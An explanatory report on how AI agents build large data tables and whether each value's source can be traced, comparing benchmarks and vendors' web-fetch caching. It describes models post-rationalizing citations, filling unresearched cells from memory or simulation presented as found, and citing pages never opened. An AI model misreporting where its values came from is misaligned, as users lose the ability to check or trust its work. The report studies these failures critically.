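# Where the values in an AI-made table come from, and whether anyone can tell

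## What it means to know where a value came from

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. When connected to a search engine, it can also look up values to fill in a table that a user describes. The provenance of a value in such a table is the record of where the value came from and what happened to it on the way. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the data behind language models, separates provenance in the narrow sense, meaning origins, from data lineage, meaning the changes that data undergo over time. Someone using a table needs both, so this report uses "provenance" to cover both.

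In an invented example, a user asks for a table of 200 public libraries with five facts about each: address, opening year, weekly hours, annual visits and website. That makes 1,000 cells, each holding one value. One row is for Marsh Street Library, which opened in 1962. Its opening-year cell correctly contains 1962, but that value could have got there in at least five ways.

The year 1962 is a retrieved value if the system fetched the history page from the library's own website during the task and copied the year. It is a cached value if the system read the same page in a copy that a search service had stored eight months earlier. It is a recalled value if the model had no document open and produced the year from what it learned in training, where some local newspaper mentioned the branch. It is an inferred value if no source stated the year and the system subtracted 50 from the date of a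 2012 article about the branch's fiftieth anniversary. It is a simulated value if the model had no evidence about Marsh Street and wrote a year that looks right for a branch library, which happened to be correct.

Lucky guesses like this are not rare in a big table. If a model picked all 200 opening years at random from the right century, with every year equally likely, about two would be exactly correct. More would be correct if it favoured the decades when towns built most of their branches.

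A value can also come by more than one route. The anniversary article might be a stored copy, for example, in which case the value inferred from it rests on a cached page. Simulation can be honest, as when a developer testing a website wants 200 plausible libraries and doesn't care whether any of them exists. Simulation becomes fabrication when the table presents the value as found or measured and the available evidence does not support it.

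### How a model gets hold of a web page

The finished cell contains the same four digits in all five cases. The way these systems work explains why no other information has to accompany the digits.

Training adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model predicts text well. The model's parametric knowledge is what it can produce from these weights alone. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that a model does not keep its training texts in their original form, and that by default the weights contain no link back to them. So when a model recalls a value such as 1962, it has no source attached, even if many training documents contained it.

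The other supply of information is the context: the text the model has before it while it writes, including the user's request and any documents or search results. The model cannot add a web page to its context unaided. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation from the company that makes the Claude models, sets out the procedure:

1. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as a web search for "Marsh Street Library opening year".
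2. Outside software runs the search.
3. The content that comes back, the payload, goes into the conversation, and the model continues writing with the payload in its context.
4. The model may request another tool, and the loop repeats until it produces a final answer or something stops it.

The software that runs this loop is the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an "agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The same is true of a table, so a missing source may be due to the harness rather than the model. The model receives a description of the tool and the result, but never the code behind the tool, so it can tell whether a page came from the live site or a stored copy only if the result includes that information.

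A citation links part of an answer to a document. In a sample from Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude looks up the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon. The search result contains the address and title of his Wikipedia article, its content in encrypted form, and a date for the page's last update. The answer gives Shannon's birth date and birthplace, with a citation containing the address, the title and an excerpt, which the tool limits to 150 characters. The excerpt includes the date but ends before any mention of a birthplace. The article may well give the birthplace too, but a reader who checks only the excerpt can confirm only the date.

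A model with a search tool does not necessarily use it for every fact. Anthropic says that Claude searches for anything the user explicitly asks it to look up, and for things such as current statistics and details of organisations that may have changed, but that it answers questions about established facts without searching. OpenAI's web search guide for developers also says that the model can choose whether to search based on the prompt. The library user did ask for research, but that single request covers 1,000 cells, and neither company's description guarantees a search for each one. A year like 1962 looks like an established fact and weekly hours look like something that changes, so the model could easily search for one and fill in the other without searching, even in the same row.

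Developers can also affect where a value comes from, because OpenAI's tool uses live access unless they restrict it to cached and indexed material. The guide's example for that setting is a query about when the Eiffel Tower opened to the public, so a correct opening year with a source, found without visiting a live page, is an ordinary result.

### True, supported, produced by the source

Suppose the Marsh Street cell links to a page on the town council's website. Someone checking the cell might ask whether 1962 is true, whether the page supports it, and whether the AI got 1962 from that page. People treat these as one question because, when all goes well, the answer to all three is yes.

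Now let the council's page contain only the phrase "opened in the early 1960s", and let the model have recalled the year and attached the link afterwards. Is the year true? Yes. Does the page support it? In part. Did the page produce it? No. Other mixtures are just as easy to construct:

| What happened | Is the year true? | Does the linked page support it? | Did the page produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
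| The model copied 1962 from a page that gives 1962 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model copied 1926 from a page with a misprint | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model recalled 1962, then linked a page that gives 1962 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model recalled 1962, then linked a page that gives "the early 1960s" | Yes | In part | No |
| The model subtracted 50 from the year of an anniversary article | Yes | Only with the subtraction | Yes |

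The last two columns reflect a distinction between correct and faithful citations in research on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model is given retrieved documents before it answers. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement. To be faithful, the citation must also refer to a document that the model retrieved and that had a causal effect on the statement. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can take "Berlin" from a retrieved document, or it can produce "Berlin" from training and then look for a document that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The answer and the cited document can be the same in both cases. If the model searches only superficially for agreement, it may cite a document that mentions Berlin but doesn't support the answer,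 such as one about the city's nightlife.

Faithfulness is a causal notion, so one way to test it is to change the year on the page and see whether the cell changes. Wallat and colleagues note that a model that had relied on the page might use other evidence or its memory once the page changed, so an unchanged 1962 would not prove that the model hadn't relied on the page. They ran a different test, which assumes that irrelevant additions to the context should not move a citation while the answer stays the same.

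Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control they thought the original lacked. They asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then pasted four words of that answer into another of the five passages in the context, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in the context. On three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, the citation moved to the passage containing the pasted words in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases. On a set built from web passages, it did so in 2.9%.

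Those figures measure how often four planted words can shift a citation in a model of modest size. Wallat and colleagues got a figure of up to 57% in 2024 from an older model, Cohere's Command R+, with a different way of counting. None of these figures is an error rate for the tables that current systems make. But the Ledger case shows that a right answer can carry a well-formed citation to a real passage that had no part in producing the answer.

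A log showing that the harness fetched the council's page establishes only that 1962 could have come from that page. Hohensinner and colleagues describe retrieval systems as preserving provenance because the system gave the model the documents, so the answer can be attributed to them. They contrast this with a system that writes its answer first and searches for sources to justify it later, which in their view only simulates tracing. The contrast is useful, but a model that had the documents in its context from the start can also add its justification afterward.

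### Three senses of "hiding"

A user who complains that a table hides its sources may mean that the sources were never recorded, that a record exists but the user cannot see it, or that the table or the model gives a false origin. Only the last of these is misreporting.

When a model recalls a year from its weights, it has no record of the source, because the weights hold no link to any document. The source can also go unrecorded when the model did read the value in a document. According to Anthropic's *Search results*, which covers documents that developers supply, citations are off until the developer turns them on. Even then, a prompt that asks only for JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, may produce few citations or none. A request for a bare table is similar, because the format has no place for sources. Anthropic advises developers who want a citation for each value to ask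 for one line per field and convert the lines into structured data afterwards.

Other records exist out of the reader's sight. OpenAI requires developers to display its tool's inline citations as prominent, clickable links, but these cover only the most relevant references. The complete list of addresses consulted is in a separate field that the developer has to request. Anthropic lets developers drop search results from the response if the model's own filtering code has already processed them. The fullest record is what Anthropic calls the transcript, which contains every tool call and every result from a run, but a spreadsheet that the user forwards to a colleague includes none of it. Even a complete list of addresses applies to the answer as a whole, so a list of 400 addresses for a table of 1,000 cells doesn't show which address belongs to which cell.

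A table can misstate where its values came from in several ways. A cell may link to a page that does not contain the year, or a note under the table may claim that every value came from a library's website when the model recalled half of them. Anthropic's guide to evaluations gives a parallel example in which an agent says it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the database contains a reservation. Similarly, a source report, the model's own statement of where an answer came from, may be accurate, but including it in the output does not make it accurate.

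Whether a statement misreports, in this sense, doesn't depend on why it was made. Four matching words are enough to explain why a citation pointed to the Batman cartoon, without assuming any intent to deceive. Similarly, a note that a value was retrieved live may only repeat the user's instructions.

### What a user does with an origin

Knowing the origin of a value tells a user how to check it. If the model retrieved the year 1962 from a page, the user can open that page, and if it read a cached copy, the date of the copy matters too. If the model inferred the year, the user can check the anniversary article and the subtraction. If the model recalled the year, there is no page to open, so the user has to research it from scratch. If the model simulated the year, there is nothing to check, and it makes sense to replace it.

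The age of a value is a separate concern, and it matters for weekly hours but not for an opening year. An eight-month-old copy may predate the current timetable. Hours the model recalled are as old as the text it learned them from, and the cell does not give that text's date.

Where a value came from also determines whether it can be used as evidence. Even though 1962 is correct, if the model guessed it, the cell gives readers no reason to believe that the branch opened that year or to trust the 1974 in the row below. An analysis or decision that relies on such cells can be wrong with no sign of the error.

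People who work with sourced tables seem to value links to the sources. *DataRecycle* (2026) describes a system that gathers scattered figures from the web into tables and keeps a link to each source. In the user study, ten participants named provenance as useful, and one contrasted checking the evidence directly with having to extract and verify facts from long AI-generated answers. These responses are evidence of what users like, but they don't show how many errors the participants caught. Links can also help readers check whether sources that agree are independent. If five websites give the same visitor count for Marsh Street, all five may have copied it from one press release. But the links cover only pages the search found, and the system may have missed a low-ranked page that contradicts the table.

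## How an agent builds a large table, and where the link to the source is lost

A finished table has a link for each cell only if every step in building it preserved the link. An agent, which is a model whose harness lets it make one tool call after another, takes about nine steps to build the library table and can lose a page's address at any of them.

Two papers describe the steps in detail. In *WideSearch*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents build large tables with little more than a search tool and a page-reading tool. In *Web2BigTable*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a more complex system, in which an orchestrator model divides the work among up to ten worker models.

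### From the request to the file

The agent must first find which 200 libraries belong in the table. A directory page may list them, and that page is the evidence for including each row, but the user's five columns have no place for it. The directory is also unlikely to contain the values for all five columns. In 201 of the 228 Korean table-building tasks in *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), at least one column has to come from somewhere other than the page that lists the members. Marsh Street's address might come from the directory and its opening year from the council's site, so one link per row would be wrong for some cells.

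Next, the orchestrator splits the list. In Web2BigTable, each worker receives a written instruction, the columns to fill, and a target of 10 to 20 items, so 200 libraries would make at least ten assignments. If the assignment contains the user's five columns and no column for sources, a worker can follow it exactly and return 100 values for 20 libraries without any source URLs.

Splitting the task among workers can also introduce values recalled from the model's training. One task in the paper asks for every concert on Taylor Swift's official tours from 2010 to 2025, and the orchestrator assigned the tours to workers by name. The request doesn't name the tours, and the published procedure has no search before the split, so the names presumably came from training. If the orchestrator had left out a tour, finding it would have depended on the one worker assigned to look for gaps.

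Each worker then runs a search, which returns addresses with short summaries, so the address and the text are still together. Tools differ in what they return when the worker opens a page. The page reader that Wong and colleagues used returns a summary of the parts that match the worker's description of what it needs. The tool call still contains the address, but the worker never sees the page's own wording, so it can't quote the sentence that contains 1962. The tool may have read either the live site or a stored copy.

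Agents open few pages. In the same tests, a single agent running OpenAI's o3 averaged about 13 searches and 6 page reads per task, and one running DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 3 searches and 1.4 page reads. Human annotators consulted 44 pages on average for a subset of the tasks. The average answer has almost 1,500 cells, so these agents can't have looked up each one separately. A low page count doesn't prove that an agent left cells unresearched, though, because a page with a long list can supply hundreds of them.

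To extract a value, the worker reads the payload and writes a row: Marsh Street, 1962, 38 hours. The source's address is still in the context, perhaps a few thousand words back, but nothing links it to the numbers unless the model writes it out again. Some values don't come from a payload at all. Wong and colleagues found that agents tended to give up after a first failed search and answer from incomplete information or from what the model already knew.

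A worker researching 20 libraries may read more text than its context can hold. Some agents in the WideSearch tests hit that limit, which ended their tasks early. A harness can avoid this by replacing the older text with a summary. If the summary reads "Marsh Street: opened 1962, open 38 hours a week", it keeps the values but loses the web addresses of the pages they came from. From then on, nothing in the model's context shows whether the year came from a page or was the model's own guess.

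What a summary keeps depends on its purpose. During training, Web2BigTable condenses each worker's log to the strategy, the search queries, the points of failure and figures on coverage. This makes sense for improving the strategy, but it wouldn't help anyone trace a value such as 1962 to its source.

The workers' partial tables then have to be combined into one. In Web2BigTable, the workers write their results into a shared text document, the workboard, which has a labelled slot for each worker. The slots show which worker supplied the Marsh Street row. Once the orchestrator joins them into one table, that information is lost unless the table has a column for it. The system discards the workboard after the run but keeps a full log of each worker's actions. Someone with access to the logs could probably trace the value 1962, but they would have to search for it, because the logs are organised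 by worker and time rather than by cell.

Workers can also read each other's slots, and each worker's model determines whether to share the addresses it has found. A worker may therefore take a value from another worker's notes without opening the page it came from.

Two workers may both return Marsh Street, perhaps because one found it under an older name. Removing the duplicate leaves one row. If both workers found 1962 on different pages, the table loses the second source. If one found 1962 and the other found 1926, the table no longer shows that they disagreed.

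A similar conflict arose in a table of research papers from two AI developers. A checking worker found eight papers whose publisher's date and preprint server date differed by more than 30 days. The user had said which date to prefer, so the system could choose between them. But the requested columns were organisation, date, title and authors, so the table had no place to note that a second date existed.

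Agents fill gaps near the end. One rule that Web2BigTable learned, for example, is to start a second round of work if more than 10% of the rows are still missing. This is probably the riskiest step for provenance, because the cells still empty tend to be those for which searches found nothing, and the model may fill them with recalled or simulated values, especially after a failed tool call. The user can make this less likely by allowing "NA" where the agent finds nothing, as a WideSearch request for a table of AMD processors does.

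Finally, the agent writes a file with only the five columns the user asked for, and the search results, summaries and logs stay in the harness. The agent can keep the source addresses only if every worker returns them from the start and every intermediate table includes them. If the user doesn't ask for sources until the end, the agent may be able to supply them only by post-rationalization.

### Scores for cells, rows and whole tables

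WideSearch is a benchmark of 200 fixed tasks for comparing systems, half in English and half in Chinese. Wong and colleagues built the tasks from real user questions in more than 15 domains, including finance, education and healthcare. A complete answer averages 939 cells in English and 2,001 in Chinese, so a library table with 1,000 cells is an ordinary size.

A scoring program matches the agent's rows to those of an answer key and compares the cells. Exact rules decide some columns and a language model judges others, such as venue names with several spellings. The success rate is the share of tables that match the key completely. The other two scores use F1, which combines precision, the share of the submitted material that is right, with recall, the share of the key that the agent found:

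F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Item F1 is calculated over cells and row F1 over complete rows. An agent that returned only 100 of the 200 libraries, with every cell correct, would have a precision of 100%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of about 67%.

| System | Perfect tables (%) | Row F1 (%) | Item F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, single agent | 4.5 | 34.0 | 52.6 |
| OpenAI o3, several agents | 5.1 | 37.8 | 57.3 |
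| One person working alone | 20.0 | 69.2 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5 mini, single agent | 4.0 | 22.1 | 33.3 |
| Web2BigTable without its learned splitting rules | 7.0 | 45.2 | 62.9 |
| Web2BigTable, full system | 38.5 | 63.5 | 80.1 |

The first three rows come from Wong and colleagues and the rest from Huang and colleagues. The human figures are based on only 20 tables, two from each of ten people, who could use any tools, including AI assistants.

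Web2BigTable achieved a large improvement with two inexpensive models, GPT-5 mini as the orchestrator and Gemini 3 Flash for the workers. Most of the gain depends on rules for splitting up a task, which the system wrote after comparing its practice tables with correct answers. In the Taylor Swift task, splitting by period produced 234 rows. Splitting by tour, and by region for the longest tour, produced 653 rows, or 556 after removing duplicates. The answer key has 534. The row F1 of 93.8% implies about 511 correct rows, so about 45 of the submitted rows were wrong or didn't belong.

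The headline figure may overstate how well the system handles new kinds of request, because the practice tasks closely resembled the test tasks. Huang and colleagues made the 20 practice tasks by altering details of the benchmark's own tasks, such as the time range, though the test tasks themselves were not in the practice set. The rule that the system applied to the Taylor Swift request even has tours as its first example of something to split by. Without the learned rules, the success rate was only 7%, and the rate for a new kind of request might fall between that and the headline figure.

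Other published results are harder to compare, because they use different models and tasks. *WebSwarm* (2026), another system that divides the work among agents, scored 10.9 points higher on row F1 and 9.8 points higher on item F1 than a single agent with the same model on the English tasks. The tasks in *DeepWideSearch* (2025) combine wide tables with facts that take several steps to find, and agents averaged a success rate of 2.39% on them. Huang and colleagues compared their system with models from 2025, so newer models may do better.

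### Twenty errors in a thousand cells

Suppose each cell in the library table has a 98% chance of being right. A table of 1,000 cells would then have 20 errors on average. If the errors are independent, meaning that one wrong cell doesn't make another more likely, the chance of a perfect table is 0.98^1000, or about 1.7 in a billion. For an even chance of a perfect table, each cell would need about a 99.93% chance of being right, which is one error in roughly 1,440 cells.

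The table would have 20 errors on average whether or not the errors are independent, but the two in a billion chance of a perfect table assumes that they are, which is unrealistic here. A worker that misreads a directory can get the same column wrong for all of its libraries, and one outdated page can supply the hours for a whole city. Suppose that errors come only in blocks of 20 cells, and that each block has a 2% chance of being entirely wrong. The table has 50 blocks and still contains 20 errors on average, but the chance that it is perfect rises to 0.98^50, or about 36%.

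Web2BigTable's scores show this kind of clustering. Its item F1 averages 80.1%, but 38.5% of its tables are perfect, so the others must average about 68%. The system also succeeded on mostly the same tasks each time. Over four runs, it produced a perfect table at least once for 40% of the tasks, barely more than the 38.5% in an average run. If every task had an independent 38.5% chance of success in each run, that figure would have been about 86%.

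Keeping the links also makes clustered errors easier to find. If a user notices that Marsh Street's hours are wrong, they can use the cell's link to look up every other cell that came from the same page. Without the links, they have to find each related error separately.

### When the documents are supplied

Searching the web adds its own difficulties, so it helps to know how well models fill tables when they already have the right documents. Zhong, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Isolated Dots*, have a benchmark of 447 tables based on 2,166 academic, financial, legal and medical documents, and its current version covers models from 2026. Its main score, Cell F1, works like item F1 but gives partial credit for partly correct cells. The models worked in four settings:

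| Setting | What the model had | Cell F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The full documents, cut off if they exceeded the context | 36.7% to 42.7% for twelve models |
| Chunk retrieval | The 50 short passages most similar to the request | 31.2% to 35.5% for five models, which scored 40.7% to 49.6% with full documents on the same three domains |
| Offline agent | Tools for reading tables of contents and individual sections | On financial tables, up from 46.7% to 60.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 39.9% to 62.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro; often below Direct on academic and legal tables |
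| Online agent | Only the documents' names, with web search and a page reader | The lowest in most combinations of model and domain |

Chunk retrieval has trouble because a passage can be similar to the request without containing the answer. For a request about "shareholder value creation", the system retrieved a statement that the board was committed to shareholder value but missed the passage with the earnings per share. Chunk retrieval can also miss part of the evidence when one cell depends on several distant passages. The loss from using chunks was smaller on the financial reports, which are by far the longest inputs, and two of the five models did slightly better with chunks than with full documents. The offline agent's gains on these reports also make sense, since it could go to the relevant section of a report too long to read whole. The online agent had to find each document from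 its name before extracting anything, with at most ten rounds of searching and reading.

Document length doesn't fully explain the low scores, because for 92% of the cells the evidence first appears within the first 128,000 tokens (word fragments), about as much as most of these models could take in. The models found 80% to 90% of the rows but filled in only 45% to 56% of the cells. They scored 81% to 96% on copying numbers but only 15% to 30% on summarising text. A graduate student with search tools scored 92.9% on a few financial tables but only 34.0% on medical ones, so some tasks are hard for anyone without the right training. The library table consists mostly of short facts, so 42.7% is probably too low a forecast for it.

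The link to a source can be lost even when the source is in the model's context, as happened in one medical table. Claude Opus 4.6 had to summarise several case reports, one patient per row. It produced the right rows and columns but filled two rows with the details of the same 34-year-old, although the patients who belonged there were 41 and 25. In the first of these rows, the sex and treatment still matched the answer key because the correct patient happened to share them with the 34-year-old, so the scoring counted both cells as correct. The benchmark identifies each medical row by the name of its source document, so the row named the right document even though the model had taken these values from a different one.

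### What the scores leave out

All these benchmarks compare values with an answer key. If the key has 1962 for Marsh Street, an agent that enters 1962 gets the same credit whether it retrieved, recalled or guessed the value.

Wong and colleagues tried to exclude tasks that a model could do from memory. They gave each candidate question to several models without tools and discarded it if any model produced a complete and correct answer. This filter is weak for tables this large, because a question would stay in the benchmark even if a model could recall 950 of its 1,000 cells. They also chose facts that don't change over time. This keeps the answer key valid, but it also favours recalled values, since they can't go out of date.

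The scoring even discourages agents from showing their sources. A table scores zero unless its column headers match those in the key in number and meaning. An agent that added a sixth column to the library table, giving the web address of each row's source, would score zero however accurate the other five were. Huang and colleagues define the task as producing a table in which every cell is "independently verified against web sources", but their scores on the benchmark measure only agreement with the key. *WideSeek-R1* (2026), which trains groups of agents for this kind of search, also uses the official WideSearch scoring code.

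A benchmark that scores the source of each cell is much harder to find, although several come near it:

- *VeriWeb* (2025) divides its 302 web research tasks into smaller ones, each with a checkable answer. This helps to locate the stage at which an agent went wrong, but the scores still concern answers.
- Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, graded 3,996 web pages that AI systems and search tools had cited, using measures such as accuracy, freshness and authority. A page can do well on all of these without having supplied the value next to it.
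- *TraceBack* (2026) includes a benchmark that links each phrase of an answer to the cells of a table that support it. The user of the library table has the opposite problem, since they have the cell and need the page.
- *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) has the most detailed answer key. For each of the 64 cells in a task, it stores the addresses of the sources, a grade for each source from official filings down to informal pages, and a label for whether independent sources agree.

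An answer key like DeepWeb-Bench's lets a grader compare an agent's sources with known good ones. But several pages can give the same opening year, so an agent that cites a page missing from the key hasn't necessarily made a mistake. A link could also match the key even if the agent added it by post-rationalization.

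## Live pages, stored copies and search snippets

A link to the right page doesn't show which version of the page the model read, or whether it read the page at all. When a model uses a web tool, the text it receives can come from:

- the website itself, which the tool contacts during the task (a live fetch)
- a copy of the page that the provider stored earlier (its cache)
- a search index, a large searchable store of web text, from which a search returns a short extract, or snippet, of each matching page

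Suppose Marsh Street Library cut its hours from 38 a week to 34 last month, and the council updated its page the same day. A live fetch returns 34, while a copy stored eight months ago gives 38. A search snippet might contain either figure, depending on when the page was last indexed, or neither, if it comes from a paragraph about the building. A value read from a snippet is a kind of cached value, because the index holds stored text. The model can cite the same address in each case, and a reader who follows the link will see 34.

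### Which version the tools read

OpenAI gives developers live access by default, which lets the tool fetch pages from their websites, though it doesn't necessarily fetch every page that way. An older preview version of the tool ignores the setting that restricts it to stored material and behaves as if live access were on.

Anthropic's page-opening tool may return a stored copy of a page, although *Web fetch tool* describes it as a source of "live web content". *Web fetch 工具*, a newer version of the documentation in Chinese, explains that the tool uses its cache unless the developer turns caching off. It advises developers to do so only when the user explicitly asks for current content or the source changes quickly, because a fresh fetch takes longer.

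Google's tool reads web pages whose addresses come from the user's prompt or from a search. According to Google Cloud's *URL context*, it tries Google's web index first and fetches the live page only if the index doesn't have it. The tool could therefore return an old version of a page that has changed since it was indexed, and Google warns that some information may be stale. Firebase's *URL context*, from Google's platform for app developers, describes the same two steps but also lists as a limitation that the tool "does not fetch live versions of web pages", which contradicts the second step.

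Amazon Bedrock is a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that lets developers use models from several companies. Its web tool, which works with OpenAI's GPT models, has two operations, Search and Fetch. According to AWS's *Web Search*, Search returns snippets and always uses Amazon's own index, even when the developer has allowed live access to websites. Fetch returns the content of a page. It checks Amazon's cache first and contacts the website only if the page isn't there and live access is on.

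| Tool | What it reads by default | What the documented output includes about a page |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI web search | Live access allowed | Address, title and position of the citation in the answer |
| Anthropic web fetch | A stored copy if it has one | Address, content and a time of retrieval |
| Google URL context | The index, then the live page if the index lacks it | Address and whether retrieval succeeded |
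| Bedrock Search | Amazon's index | Address, title and position of the citation in the answer |
| Bedrock Fetch | The cache, then the live page if the cache lacks it and the developer has permission | The same, if the model cites the page |

None of these outputs has a field for whether a page was live or stored.

### How old is the copy?

OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a mode for organisations with strict data rules, in which ChatGPT searches only OpenAI's indexed and cached content. Some regulated workspaces have this mode on by default, possibly with no on-screen label. An employee might notice the mode only when ChatGPT can't open a particular page or gives an old result.

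The results may also not show when OpenAI stored a page, and OpenAI does not commit to refreshing any particular address on a schedule. OpenAI therefore advises against this mode for work that needs "audit-grade evidence", such as proof of what a page contained on a given date. For that, it recommends an official source, an uploaded file or an archived record. The pages most likely to be missing or out of date include new pages, rarely visited pages, pages deep inside a website and pages that load their content with scripts. A branch library's timetable could easily fit the last three descriptions.

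Anthropic's fetch tool returns a time in a field called `retrieved_at`. If this is when Anthropic stored the copy, the user can tell how old the copy is. If it is when Claude requested the page, an eight-month-old copy could carry today's date. Anthropic defines the field only as the time "when the content was retrieved", which could mean either. An older version of the documentation, from before developers could turn off the cache, has the same definition. So does Anthropic's *Class: Anthropic::Models::WebFetchBlock*, a reference page for programmers, which also allows the field to be empty.

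The documentation therefore doesn't settle the question. On either reading, though, the content is no newer than `retrieved_at`. Turning off the cache removes the ambiguity, because the request and the retrieval then happen together.

A developer could also find out with a web page that displays the current time. They would fetch it, then fetch it again an hour later with the cache on. If the second result shows the old time on the page but a new `retrieved_at`, the field gives the time of the request. If both times are old, it gives the time the copy was made. If both are new, the tool didn't use its cache, and the developer has to try again.

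A case from July 2026 shows why the age of a copy matters. In *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (2026), an author at Classmethod, a Japanese reseller of Anthropic's services, describes asking Claude about a new kind of table in the messaging program Slack. Claude said the table was limited to 101 rows and 10,000 characters. ChatGPT gave limits of 201 rows and 20,000 characters, which matched Slack's official documentation. Claude linked to the correct page but kept repeating the old figures, even when the author switched models and asked again.

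The author thought the cache was the most likely cause but found no way to bypass it in Anthropic's chat product. The explanation is plausible, though the author doesn't report trying the same request with the cache off. Claude could also have taken the old limits from a search snippet. If the cache was the cause, the value did come from Slack's page, which supported it when Anthropic stored the copy but no longer did when the author followed the link. Asking again might not have helped, because each attempt could have read the same copy.

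### Less than the whole page

Reading whole pages takes up a lot of a model's context. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens, so one page for each of the 200 libraries would take about 500,000. OpenAI limits the context for web search to 128,000 tokens, even for models that can take in more. It also caps the search text returned in one run, unless the developer removes the cap. These limits are a good reason to build large tables from snippets.

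According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches Web Search for OpenAI GPT models* (2026), Bedrock's search extracts relevant passages instead of returning raw pages, which saves context and time. Each search call returns up to 11 results by default, and developers can set the limit to 5 or 25. Queries in the same call share that limit. At the default setting, a call with queries about ten libraries would return about one snippet for each, and some might get none.

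A snippet is good evidence for an opening year if it contains the sentence that gives the year. But it can leave out context that changes the meaning. For example, "Marsh Street, 38 hours a week" might appear under a heading about the summer timetable, and nothing in the snippet given to the model would show that.

Even a fetched page may arrive incomplete. Anthropic lets developers set a maximum length, and its fetch tool cuts off longer text. In newer versions of the tool, Claude can write code that filters a page, and the passages this code discards never reach the model. In mid-2026, Anthropic warned that the tool didn't support websites that build their pages with JavaScript, a programming language that runs in the reader's browser. A council site that loads its timetable this way might come back without the timetable.

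The response includes what Anthropic's tool returned, unless the developer has chosen to leave out pages that Claude's code already processed. With Google's tool, according to the independent tester rhyannonjoy, the page text goes straight into the model's context and doesn't appear in the response. The developer can see that retrieval succeeded, but not what text the model received or where the tool cut it off.

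### Citations to pages the model did not open

AWS warns developers that a citation can be based on a search snippet alone and "does not mean the cited page was fetched". A citation also does not show whether the content came from the cache or the live web.

In *Amazon Bedrock Web Search の external_web_access が有効化されたので、GPT-5.6 Lunaで試してみた* (2026), Classmethod tested Bedrock's web search on 20 August 2026. With the live-access setting on, the tester asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, for the current temperature in Tokyo three times. The model opened no pages in the first two runs, but it cited three weather pages in the first and one in the second. In the third, it opened a page on a Japanese weather site but cited three other pages, one of them on the same site. In a separate weather run, it again opened a page on that site but cited only Yahoo and a newspaper.

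In these four runs, the model opened none of the pages it cited, though it may have opened other pages that weren't useful. A user who asks for a current temperature would probably assume that the model had opened the weather page it cites. Four runs are too few to estimate how often this happens.

### When every fetch fails and the answer still has citations

On Bedrock, an ordinary combination of settings can make every fetch fail. AWS has separate permissions for searching, for fetching and for letting a fetch reach the live web, as AWS's *Identity and access management for Web Search* explains. A program building the library table could run into trouble like this:

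1. The developer gives the program a ready-made set of permissions called `AmazonBedrockFullAccess`. Despite the name, it allows Search and Fetch but not access to the live web.
2. The developer leaves the setting `external_web_access` at its default, `true`, so every fetch asks for live access.
3. The model searches for Marsh Street and receives snippets. This works, because Search never contacts the live web.
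4. The model tries to fetch the council's page. AWS finds that the live-web permission is missing and refuses the fetch before checking the cache, so the model doesn't even get a stored copy.
5. The model carries on with the snippets and writes its answer. The request returns HTTP status 200, the standard code for success, and the answer can still include citations.

The same thing would happen with every page for all 200 libraries. AWS says the failure might not be mentioned in the answer. The user could receive a full table, with a link beside each value, from a model that hadn't opened any of the pages.

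The developer can fix this by granting the missing permission or by setting `external_web_access` to `false`. The second option gets the program more text because AWS lets it read the cache once it stops requesting the live web.

The values in such a table may still be right, since a snippet can contain the opening year. If it doesn't, the model has to leave the cell empty, search again or produce a year from somewhere else.

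### What Amazon's log records

AWS has an audit log, CloudTrail, that can reveal the refused fetches. AWS's *Monitor Web Search* lists what it records for each Fetch call, including:

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| `fetchMode` | Whether Fetch could use only the cache or the live web as well; for a refused call, the mode it requested |
| `urlCount` | The number of addresses in the call |
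| `fetchedSources` | How many pages came from `CACHE` and how many from `EXTERNAL_WEB` |
| `failedUrlCount` | The number of addresses that returned no content |
| `errorCode` | `AccessDenied` if the live-web permission was missing |

For a completed call, the cached pages, live pages and failures add up to the number of addresses. A call with eight addresses might show five from `CACHE`, two from `EXTERNAL_WEB` and one failure. A refused call has no `fetchedSources` because Fetch never tried to retrieve anything.

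CloudTrail doesn't record any of this by default. The customer has to turn on the logging and pay extra for it, so someone who becomes suspicious after the table is finished may find no log. AWS tells customers to use the log, not the model's response, to detect a refused fetch, so a customer without the log may have no dependable way to detect one.

Even with logging on, the counts are per call, not per table cell. CloudTrail omits the search queries, addresses and results by design, so in the example of eight addresses, it wouldn't show which page failed.

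A developer who saved the model's responses could sometimes work out more. The responses in Classmethod's test list each address the model tried to open. If every Fetch call contained one address, the developer could probably match the calls to the log by time and learn that the council's page came from the cache. But the log fields don't give the cached copy's age or show whether the 38 in Marsh Street's cell came from that page or from a snippet the model had read earlier.

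### How Amazon's description changed

AWS revised its documentation after August 2026, and the two descriptions differ on what happens when content is missing:

| Situation | August 2026 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| The cache doesn't have the page | The model may tell the user or answer from "the best information it has" | Fetch tries the live page if it has permission; AWS no longer describes what the model does if the page is unavailable |
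| The program requests live access without the permission | The model uses snippets and cached pages, and reports that it couldn't reach the live web | Every fetch fails before the cache is checked, and the answer may not mention it |
| The search results don't support an answer | The model tells the user and doesn't fill the gap from training | The same |

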